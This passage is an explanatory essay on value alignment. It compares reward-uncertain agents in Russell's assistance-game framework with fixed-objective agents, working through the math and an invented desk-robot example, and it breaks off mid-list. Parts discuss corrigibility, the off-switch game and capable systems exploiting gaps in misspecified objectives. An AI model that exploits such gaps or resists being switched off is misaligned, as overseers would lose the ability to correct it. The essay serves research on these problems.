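# Is an AI that is uncertain about its objective better than one with a fixed objective?

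## Two kinds of agent and the claim that one is better

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The word covers robots, software, thermostats and people, and it does not imply acting on anyone's behalf. The usual way to build an agent is to write down an objective and let the machine work out which actions achieve it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and lead author of a widely used AI textbook, calls this the standard model of AI and thinks it is a mistake. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed replacing it with a machine that pursues what people want, starts out unsure what that is, and learns it from them. The case for such a machine is that even a flawed one should do better than a machine with a fixed objective.

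### Rewards and misspecification

Researchers usually write an objective as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it compares actions by their *expected reward*, the sum of each possible outcome's reward times its probability. An action with a 70 percent chance of a reward of 10 and a 30 percent chance of a reward of −5 has an expected reward of 5.5. An agent that acts many times adds up the rewards along the way, often giving later ones somewhat less weight. Such an agent needs a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation it might meet.

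The *true reward* is the function that scores outcomes as the person concerned would want them scored. Designers can't look it up, so they write a function they hope comes close, and the difference between the two is *misspecification*. (The word also covers other design errors, such as wrong assumptions about how people behave.) *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with the standard example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. His food and his daughter turned to gold too, and a more competent wish-granter would not have helped him, because the wish was granted exactly as he stated it.

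Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons to expect misspecified objectives to do more harm as AI improves. People will put more capable systems in charge of more important matters, and those systems will be better at exploiting any gap between the written objective and the intended one. This can happen without malice, because the system has no access to the intended objective and so cannot detect the gap.

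### The fixed-objective agent

A *fixed-objective agent* takes the reward function it was given as the complete and correct statement of what to pursue, though it can be very unsure about everything else. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, points out that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but kept assuming that machines would know the objective perfectly.

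That assumption limits what a fixed-objective agent can infer from a human protest. If somebody shouts "stop", the agent can treat the shout as evidence about what the person is likely to do next, but not as evidence that the objective is wrong, because its design does not allow for that possibility.

### The reward-uncertain agent

A *reward-uncertain agent* pursues the true reward without knowing what it is. To build one, a designer has to supply three things.

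The designer of an uncertain agent gives it a set of possible reward functions and a *prior*, which is the probability of each function before any evidence comes in. Any function the designer leaves out has a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

The agent also needs a *human model*, an assumption about how likely a person is to act in each way, given what that person wants. Without one, behavior carries no information about reward. One crude model has people always choosing the best action. A common and gentler one, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions exponentially more likely than worse ones but leaves room for mistakes. Given a human model, the agent updates by Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ stands for a candidate reward and $a$ for something the person does, then

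$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The left side is the *posterior*, the agent's probability for that reward after seeing the action. A candidate reward becomes more probable when it made the action more likely than the other candidates did.

The third part is a rule for choosing actions. The standard rule picks the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the candidates and allowing for what the agent may learn later. But the first two parts don't require this rule. Rohin Shah, in a newsletter summary of Russell's book and the papers behind it, writes that one reward-learning method gives the agent the right uncertainty but doesn't settle how the agent should use it. A designer could instead tell the agent to prepare for the worst candidate.

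The label "uncertain" can mislead, because this agent also has a fixed aim, which is reward for the human. Only its estimate of what that involves changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a formal model, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of inferring a reward function from behavior; "cooperative" signals that the person takes part as a player. Most researchers now call the model an *assistance game*. It is a tuple,

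$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

with these elements:

| Element | In plain words |
|---|---|
| $S$ | the states the world can be in |
| $A^H, A^R$ | the actions open to the human and to the robot |
| $T$ | the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and both actions |
| $\Theta, R$ | the possible settings $\theta$ of what the human wants, and the reward function that each setting produces |
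| $P_0$ | the probabilities of each starting state and each $\theta$ |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, which fixes how much later rewards count |

Play begins with a random draw from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward, and observe each other's action. The robot's policy can depend on everything it has seen so far, but not directly on $\theta$.

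Because the human and the robot share a reward, the robot learns and the human teaches whenever doing so raises that reward, and nobody has to program or instruct them to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that an optimal pair of policies can depend only on the current state and the robot's posterior, so the robot can discard the rest of the history.

The tuple in the 2016 formulation does not include a model of the human. The human's behavior is part of the solution, an optimal pair of policies that is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw $\theta$. Real people have not worked out their half of an optimal pair, so anyone building an assistant has to supply some description of human behavior. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did so explicitly in *AssistanceZero*, where they fixed a human policy and trained the assistant to respond to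 it as well as possible.

The experiment used the building game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goal structures, whereas earlier studies had handled around ten candidate rewards. Working alone, the simulated human finished about 71 percent of a house in 200 building actions. With the assistant, it finished about 80 percent in 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant. So people can build reward-uncertain agents for fairly complex tasks. But the experiment did not compare the assistant with a fixed-objective agent that had a slightly wrong blueprint, which is the comparison at issue here.

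Mainstream AI adopted a different method. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a co-author of one of the follow-up papers, describes the default by 2022 as training a model of human preferences, then training a neural network to score well on it. No human acts alongside the machine in that method, and it has no explicit place for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. The retrospective attributes this choice to assistance games being too hard to apply to large models.

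### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible*, Russell traces the problem with fixed objectives to the way AI researchers define intelligence. We call humans intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and researchers applied the same definition to machines. But machines have no objectives of their own, so someone has to supply them, and nobody has a reliable way to supply the right ones. Russell instead proposes machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. Because those objectives are in us rather than in the machine, the machine will be uncertain about them, which Russell calls "a feature, not a bug".

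Three design principles follow, and Russell restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell makes the same case by arguing that it is irrational for humans to release a machine with a fixed objective when there is a significant chance that the objective differs from their own. He allows that the standard model is fine where people can specify the objective completely within the machine's scope of action, as in a board game, and treats it as an extreme special case of the new model. He also grants that if no further evidence about the objective can ever arrive, an uncertain agent might as well pursue the average of its candidate rewards, and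 it then acts like a fixed-objective agent. Any advantage it has must therefore come from information it receives while running.

Russell's case rests on three promised behaviors:

- The agent asks when it is unsure, and more generally defers to people, which includes letting them switch it off. The support for this last part comes from a small model called the off-switch game.
- It avoids irreversible actions, or in Russell's wider phrase, its behavior is "minimally invasive" where it does not know what people value.
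- It treats what people do as evidence about what they want. Russell counts choices, commands and requests, and also inaction and the things people have made.

In a 2020 interview with Quanta Magazine, he named two large difficulties with the third: human behavior is so far from rational that it may be very hard to infer the preferences behind it, and those preferences change.

### Better by what standard?

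The claim needs a more exact form before anyone can test it. Take two agents of equal capability, with the same sensors, the same knowledge of how the world works and the same skill at planning. Give them equally fallible designers. Write $R^*$ for the true reward and $V(\pi; R^*)$ for the expected true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. The claim is then

$$V(\pi_U; R^*) > V(\pi_F; R^*),$$

where the fixed-objective agent's policy $\pi_F$ is the best one for the reward its designer wrote, and the reward-uncertain agent's policy $\pi_U$ is the best one for the prior and human model that its designer wrote.

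The condition about designers is easy to overlook, but the comparison is unfair without it. A fixed-objective agent with a wrong reward will do worse than a reward-uncertain agent with a correct prior and a correct model of the human. But a designer who forgot something when writing the fixed reward can forget the same thing when listing the uncertain agent's candidate rewards.

A fixed-objective agent is a reward-uncertain agent whose prior puts all its probability on one reward. The best reward-uncertain design therefore cannot be worse than the best fixed-objective design, but we learn very little from this about the design that a fallible person will actually produce.

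The existing theorems do not settle the question either. Russell cites a proof that, under certain assumptions about its prior, a robot solving an assistance game has non-negative value to humans compared with having no robot at all. The assumptions matter, because Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot that learns preferences can leave a person worse off than if they had acted alone when its model omits something the person cares about. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, instead measures "assistance regret", the shortfall from the best joint behavior that could be picked out in hindsight. Even if an agent had low assistance regret, one would still have to work out separately how a fixed-objective agent would have done.

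"Better" can also mean at least three things. An agent can do better *on average*, getting more true reward across the range of situations and designers' mistakes. It can do better *in the worst case*, so that its most harmful result is less harmful. Or it can be *easier to correct*, meaning people can stop or change it once they see something is wrong. Researchers call this last property *corrigibility*, and they want it especially when the agent's objective is mistaken.

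An agent can easily do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A robot that never moves has an excellent worst case, at least where inaction is harmless, but its average performance is useless. A robot that obeys every stop command is easy to correct but may still do serious damage before anyone notices. If a person presses the stop button by mistake, a robot that ignores it does better on that occasion but becomes harder to correct on all the others.

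Russell's statements draw on all three. The non-negative value theorem concerns averages, minimally invasive behavior sounds more like protection against bad cases, and letting people switch the machine off is corrigibility. In his 2020 talk *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell went further and claimed that making an AI more capable leads to worse outcomes if it has a badly chosen fixed objective, but to better outcomes under the new model. This claim is stronger than the inequality above, which compares two agents at one level of capability and could hold even if both produced worse outcomes as they became more capable.

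### Two rival explanations

If reward-uncertain agents do behave better, the reason might be caution rather than uncertainty about the objective. Shah describes an experiment in which an agent learns its task among dirt and grass and later meets lava, which its designer's reward didn't account for. The agent steers around the lava. Shah notes that this requires both the agent's uncertainty about the reward and a risk-averse rule for choosing actions, and that the same agent would also steer around pots of gold if it had never seen any in training. If the risk-averse rule is what matters, a designer could add a similar rule to a fixed-objective agent and leave out the uncertainty about the reward.

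The other suspicion is that making an AI uncertain about its objective leaves the specification problem unsolved, since a designer who cannot write a correct reward must now write a correct prior and a correct model of the human.

### A robot and a desk

An invented example, small enough to work through by hand, helps to keep these possibilities apart. A robot is clearing a desk with some papers on it. It can shred the papers, leave them, or ask the owner first, which costs 0.1 for the interruption. The true reward is as follows:

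| Action | If the papers are waste | If the papers are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shred | +1 | −5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | −0.1, plus the result of shredding or leaving | −0.1, plus the result of shredding or leaving |

The papers are "needed" if the owner wants them kept, and the chance $p$ of this is 0.1. The robot can see the papers but not what the owner wants.

The fixed-objective robot's designer told it only that a clear desk is worth +1. The reward-uncertain robot has two candidate rewards, one for each column of the table, with a prior of 0.9 on waste and 0.1 on needed. It also has a human model. In the simplest version of that model, the owner always answers truthfully and correctly.

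Both robots have the same camera and shredder, and both can ask the owner questions. The first designer forgot that papers can matter. The second designer can make the same kind of mistake by setting the prior far from the real $p$, overestimating how reliable the owner's answers are, or leaving out the "needed" column.

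## When uncertainty about the objective changes a decision

Russell concedes that an uncertain agent that can learn nothing more about the objective might as well pursue the average of its candidate rewards. The proof is short, and it implies that an agent can benefit from this uncertainty only if it can learn more about the objective.

### Why only the average matters

Suppose an agent has candidate rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and gives each a probability $P(R_i)$. Its *average reward* scores every state $s$ by the probability-weighted mean of the candidates' scores:

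$$\bar R(s) = \sum_i P(R_i)\,R_i(s).$$

Now take any policy $\pi$. The policy and the workings of the world together fix how likely the agent is to pass through each state. If nothing the agent observes depends on which candidate is true, those likelihoods are the same for every candidate. With $s_t$ for the state at time $t$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, the policy's expected value across the candidates is

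$$\sum_i P(R_i)\,V(\pi; R_i) = \sum_i P(R_i)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i P(R_i)\,R_i(s_t)\Big] = V(\pi; \bar R).$$

The middle step swaps the order of two averages, which linearity of expectation allows. Because the first and last expressions are equal for every policy, the policy that is best on average across the candidate rewards is also best for $\bar R$. An agent with a thousand candidate rewards therefore behaves like an agent with the fixed objective $\bar R$. It can still learn about things other than the reward, such as where the walls are or whether a door is locked.

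An AI that will get no more evidence about its reward can plan as well with the mean of its posterior over rewards as with the full posterior, however wide that posterior is. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for finite sets of states in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Their program inferred a distribution over rewards from an expert's behavior, and the theorem let it plan with the mean of that distribution instead of attempting a much harder search. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues extended the proof to infinite sets of states, as long as total rewards stay bounded. They then trained a model on examples of behavior paired with known rewards. Under standard assumptions and with unlimited data, such a model learns the posterior mean.

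Researchers who defend reward uncertainty also acknowledge that it does not always change a decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls it well known that an agent can replace a distribution over rewards with its mean. The paper adds that this assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward, and that an off switch breaks the assumption because a person's decision to press it is evidence about the reward. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) says that maximizing expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", so the robot in that paper plans for the worst candidate reward function instead.

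### The desk without questions

The invented desk robot shows how little uncertainty can do by itself. Suppose it cannot ask the owner anything and has to choose between shredding the papers and leaving them. Shredding earns $+1$ if the papers are waste and $-5$ if the owner needs them, so with a probability $p$ that the owner needs them, its average reward is

$$(1-p)(1) + p(-5) = 1 - 6p.$$

Leaving the papers earns 0. At $p = 0.1$, shredding has an expected reward of 0.4, so the uncertain robot shreds. The fixed-objective robot expects a reward of 1 and also shreds. Both destroy needed papers on one desk in ten and earn an average true reward of 0.4. The uncertain robot accounts for the chance that the papers are needed, but here that doesn't change its decision.

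The uncertain robot stops shredding only when $p$ exceeds $1/6$. If the owner needs the papers 30 percent of the time, and the robot's prior reflects this, shredding has an average reward of $-0.8$ and the robot leaves the papers alone. The fixed-objective robot keeps shredding and loses an average of 0.8 per desk. The uncertain robot does better, but the fixed-objective robot's designer could have gotten the same result by setting the reward for shredding to $-0.8$. The uncertain design is more convenient here because it is probably easier to write "owners need about a third of these papers, and losing one is bad" than to work out the right number for every kind of desk.

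The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If shredding needed papers meant a loss of 10 instead of 5, the expected value of shredding would be $1 - 11p$, or $-0.1$ at $p = 0.1$, and the robot would leave the papers alone. Doubling every number in the "needed" column doesn't change what the owner prefers when the papers are needed, but it doubles that column's weight in the average, which is enough to reverse the robot's decision. So a designer has to get the candidates' scales right relative to each other, as well as their probabilities.

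### What can make the behavior differ

An agent that is uncertain about its reward can act differently from an equally capable agent with a fixed objective only if its reward, averaged over its uncertainty, differs from the other agent's, if it expects to get evidence about the true reward, or if it uses a rule other than maximizing expected reward. This ignores ties between equally good actions.

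The papers were saved at $p = 0.3$ because the average was different. A different average can help a great deal, because a designer who lists several things people might want may get a better average than one who commits to a single guess. But a fixed-objective agent can use the same average once the designer has it.

Changing the decision rule usually means adding risk aversion. A desk robot that scores each action by its lowest value under any candidate objective gives shredding $-5$ and leaving the papers 0. It therefore leaves the papers whenever $p$ is above zero, even at one in a million. At $p = 0.1$, it misses the 0.4 that the other robots gain on average.

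An agent that maximizes expected reward does not need a different decision rule to seek information. If its policies can respond to later evidence, it will look for evidence whenever the likely improvement in its decisions outweighs the reward lost by looking. A fixed-objective agent also values information, but only about the world, such as whether the shredder is jammed, and not about its objective.

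The King Midas story fits this pattern. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) suggests that things could have gone well if the genie had been aware of its uncertainty and had taken the chance to learn more, for example by asking "are you really sure? even food?" Being aware of its uncertainty might not have helped without asking, because a genie that thought Midas probably meant the wish literally, and had no way to check, could still have turned the food to gold as the option with the higher expected value.

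### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good showed in a 1967 note that acting on more evidence never has a lower expected value, provided the evidence is free. He was answering a question that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. If one probability is correct relative to a little evidence and another is correct relative to a lot, why should anybody prefer to act on the second? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of Good's idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

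The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The agent always picks the action with the highest expected value, including after the observation.
- It has exact probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule.
- The observation costs nothing, which rules out delay and lost options as well as money.
- Making the observation does not alter the facts on which the payoffs depend.

Let $H_i$ be the ways things might be, $u_{ij}$ the value of action $j$ if $H_i$ is true, and $E_k$ the possible results of the observation. Acting at once is worth

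$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

Observing first and then choosing is worth

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(E_k)P(H_i \mid E_k) = P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)$. Define $f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$, which is how much action $j$ contributes in the cases where the result is $k$. Observing first is then worth $\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)$. Acting at once is worth $\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$, because the probabilities of the results add up to 1 under each $H_i$. The theorem is the inequality

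$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

The inequality holds because an agent that can choose a separate action for each result can also choose the same action for all of them. The two sides are equal only when a single action is best whatever the result. So free information has positive value exactly when it might change what the agent does.

In the invented desk example, suppose the robot can check the papers for the owner's handwriting without losing any reward, and that handwriting appears on half of all needed papers and a tenth of all waste. At $p = 0.1$, finding handwriting raises the probability that the owner needs the papers from 10 to about 36 percent, so the robot leaves them. Finding none lowers the probability to about 6 percent, so the robot shreds them. Checking raises its expected reward from 0.4 to 0.56. Now suppose the robot can check only for coffee stains,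 which appear on 15 percent of needed papers and 10 percent of waste. A stain raises the probability to only 14 percent, which is still below $1/6$. The robot shreds the papers whether or not it finds a stain, so checking doesn't raise its expected reward.

To apply the theorem to objectives, let the $H_i$ be candidate rewards and the actions be policies. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner defines the value of reward information as the gap between learning the true reward before acting and never learning it:

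$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_\pi V(\pi; R)\Big] - \max_\pi V(\pi; \bar R) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The second term uses the average reward because an agent that never learns more can do no better than maximize $\bar R$. The first term is larger whenever no single policy is best for all the candidate rewards. Good's theorem therefore starts to matter when an uncertain agent is no longer equivalent to one that maximizes the average reward.

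*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to evidence that is itself uncertain, but *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) shows that it does not hold for agents with imprecise probabilities.

The more important limit for the comparison with fixed-objective agents is that the theorem is about expected value calculated from the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the desk robot has the owner's habits backwards, so that the owner writes on half of the waste and a tenth of the needed papers, then glancing lowers its true average reward from 0.4 to 0, even though it expected to gain 0.16. Good's proof that a Bayesian agent should welcome free evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that the people it works for will benefit.

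### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate is often one that was too high by chance. It is a separate reason to distrust the option that looks best, though it is easy to confuse with the value of information or risk aversion.

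In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. When each option is one standard deviation better than the next, it is 0.54, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. The original paper reported 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in their simulation.

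A choice can turn out worse than expected without being a bad decision. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he attributes the problem to an overly optimistic estimate of what the choice will bring. The three options in the example are all worthless, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen. The optimism does harm once there is a safe alternative. If the example had a fourth option with a known value of 0.5, a decision maker who took the estimates at face value would pass it over for a worthless one about 67 percent of the time.

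Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If the prior for an option's true value has mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate $x$ has error variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected value for normal distributions is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - m).$$

The Bayesian correction pulls noisier estimates closer to the prior mean. If the prior is correct, the expected disappointment disappears, because each corrected value is the average true value given the estimates, and choosing the highest one adds no new error. The correction doesn't change the ranking if all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, but it can when some estimates are less reliable than others.

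A designer's reward function is also an estimate, and an agent that searches millions of plans for the highest written reward will tend to find plans that the designer overrated. A fixed-objective agent accepts those scores, while a reward-uncertain agent with a good prior lowers them. But the uncertain agent does this by changing the average reward it assigns to those plans, which it can do without gathering evidence after its release or being risk-averse.

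Suppose that after all such corrections a plan is still equally likely to yield a reward of $+10$ or $-9$, while doing nothing yields 0. An agent that maximizes expected reward and cannot learn more goes ahead, since the average is 0.5. An agent that judges plans by their worst case refuses. An agent that can find out beforehand which result it would get should give up as much as 4.5 in reward to do so, because knowing the result raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 5.

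## Treating human behavior as evidence

An agent benefits from being uncertain about its objective only if it can learn more about that objective. Under Russell's third principle, human behavior is a source of further evidence. How much the agent learns from a person's action depends on its model of human behavior.

### The Boltzmann model

Most researchers use the Boltzmann model. Suppose a person picks an option $c$ from a set $C$, and write $r(c)$ for what an option is worth to them. The model gives

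$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better options. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best. If there are only two options and one is better by $d$, the person picks it with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta d})$. With $\beta = 1$, that probability is 73 percent when $d = 1$ and over 99 percent when $d = 5$, so the person makes large mistakes much less often than small ones.

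Psychologists and economists have used the formula for decades. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from the assumption that people settle for results that fall short of the best by some average amount. Of all the patterns of choice that would produce that average shortfall, the Boltzmann pattern is the most random, so it adds no further assumption about how people go wrong. But real people go wrong in particular ways, which causes problems later.

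The agent puts this probability into Bayes' rule to update its prior. If every candidate reward made the choice equally likely, it learns nothing.

### What counts as a choice

The formula needs a set of options and a value for each one. Both are obvious when a person watches two recordings of a robot and says which is better, but much less obvious when someone shoves the robot's arm. Jeon and colleagues first list what the person could have done instead. They then translate each option into robot behavior, because the reward function scores only what the robot does, not shoves or button presses.

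| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What the options mean |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Demonstrate any other path | The paths themselves |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Push it any other way | The robot's planned path, bent by each push |
| Switches the robot off | Nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Give any other instruction the robot understands | A random path that fits each instruction |
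| Leaves a room in some state | Leave it in any other state | The human histories that would end in each state |

Under this scheme, even switching the robot off counts as a choice between two options, and the person who does it probably values stopping at that point more than whatever the robot was about to do. The reward function a designer writes can also count as a choice of this kind.

The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot crossed a grid with lava, and the simulated person could either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so a sensible person would switch the robot off. A robot that considered the corrections the person had passed up became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the shutdown. The advantage disappeared when the person chose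 between the two kinds of feedback at random.

The weak point of the scheme is the middle column, because nobody observes the options a person had in mind. A robot that assumes the wrong options can draw the wrong conclusion from the person's behavior.

### The desk with the owner watching

In the invented desk example, suppose that when the robot reaches for the papers, the owner snatches them back with probability 0.8 if they are needed and 0.05 if they are waste. These numbers fit the Boltzmann model if the owner notices the robot four times out of five and has a $\beta$ of about 2.7. An owner who notices almost never lets needed papers go, since that would lower the payoff by 5. Saving waste gives up only the $+1$ for a clear desk, and an owner who notices makes that mistake about one time in sixteen.

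With a prior of 0.1 that the papers are needed, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{needed} \mid \text{snatch}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.125} = 0.64.$$

The expected reward for shredding drops from 0.4 to $-2.84$, so the robot leaves the papers alone even if the owner puts them back on the desk. If the owner doesn't react, the chance that the papers are needed falls to about 2 percent, and the robot shreds them with more confidence than before. Waiting for a reaction raises the robot's expected reward from 0.4 to about 0.76, if there is no penalty for the delay.

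The fixed-objective robot also sees the owner snatch the papers, but learns nothing about its goal from this. If the owner then puts the papers down and looks away, the robot shreds them, for an average true reward of $-2.84$.

The fixed-objective robot's designer could have added a rule against shredding anything a person has taken back, and the two robots would then do equally well in this case. But the designer would also need separate rules for a shout, a hand resting on the pile, and a sticky note. The uncertain robot handles all of these with one formula, provided its model of human behavior covers them.

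### Reading a room

People can also infer what others want without seeing them do anything. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. You have probably never been in that situation, but you would take care not to knock it over because somebody clearly put a lot of effort into building it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot sees one snapshot $s_0$ of a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time. For each candidate reward $\theta$, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended in that snapshot:

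$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta).$$

The algorithm uses a model similar to the Boltzmann model to calculate the probability of each history, then searches for the reward that makes the snapshot most likely. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, Alice probably cared about it, since otherwise she might well have broken it by now. The snapshot is much weaker evidence about whether she likes walking on carpet, because the carpet would look the same either way.

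Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds. In all but one, the written reward left out something that mattered. In the first, for example, the written reward was only for reaching a purple door. RLSP inferred a reward and added it to the written one. The comparison included a fixed-objective agent, which took the written reward as complete, and two agents with built-in caution. One of these was penalized for any change to the features of the room, and the other for making states of the world harder to reach.

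| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the floor | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no written reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, complete written reward | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
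| Train needs a battery, incomplete written reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The agent with a penalty for change broke the toy train immediately, because a moving train kept changing the room. In the apple test, the RLSP agent observed two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more.

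RLSP broke the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences. The robot did better with less information. When it was told only that Alice could have started anywhere, it avoided the vase because some of her possible routes passed it. The robot also had to assume how long Alice had been acting, and it learned little if the assumed time was too short. If the time was too long, it still learned what to avoid but underestimated how much she cared about her tasks, since someone who strongly wanted apples would have picked more than two in that time.

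RLSP did at least as well as the fixed-objective agent on every test, but the comparison favored it because the researchers gave it a hand-written list of features that included the number of broken vases. If the imagined designer had left vases out of that list as well as the reward, the robot would have broken them. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) partly addressed this by having the system learn its own features, along with a model for running human actions backwards. In a physics simulator, the program could reproduce a specific skill from a single snapshot of somebody performing it.

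RLSP also keeps only the most likely reward from its posterior. Its good results therefore come from learning about the reward before acting, and don't show that staying uncertain afterwards helps.

### Different rewards behind the same behavior

Even with a perfect model of how a person behaves, a robot can be unable to work out the reward from that behavior. A desk owner who never makes mistakes will take back needed papers whether losing them would lower the reward by 5 or by 500. The robot learns which outcome the owner prefers but not by how much, and the size of the loss can determine whether it should shred the next pile.

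An owner who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than one who never does. In the Boltzmann model, people make mistakes less often when more is at stake, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the loss. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with each kind of behavior when data is unlimited. Perfect demonstrations leave more possible rewards than Boltzmann-rational ones do. But this depends on people's mistakes following the Boltzmann pattern precisely, and many other kinds of noise would not reveal how much people care.

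The leftover ambiguity often does no harm, because the same actions may be best under all the remaining rewards. It becomes dangerous when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose an action leads to result A or result B with equal probability, and the agent has learned that the action is worth 2 on average. A could be worth 4 and B nothing, or A could be worth 100 and B $-96$. If the action always leads to A in the new environment, it is worth 4 in the first case and 100 in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when rewards can depend on an action's result, the learned reward can be essentially anything wherever the new environment works differently from the old one.

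*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous even after unlimited, idealized feedback. The natural remedy is to watch people in more than one environment. Since demonstrations take effort to collect, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it observes people. It cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the ones that should reduce its uncertainty most. Villin and colleagues prove that the resulting reward transfers to any environment, and that the rate at which the learner improves doesn't depend on how many environments were available.

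### Preference or mistake?

All of this assumes the agent knows how people turn what they want into what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an agent that has to learn this too. It describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward and $p$ is a *planner*, a function that turns a reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases and limits. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

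The observer can't do it from behavior alone. For any behavior and any reward whatever, some planner connects the two. Suppose the observer can already predict perfectly what a person will do in every situation. These explanations still fit:

- The person wants nothing, and would act this way whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
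- The person wants the opposite of that, and always picks the worst action by their own standards.

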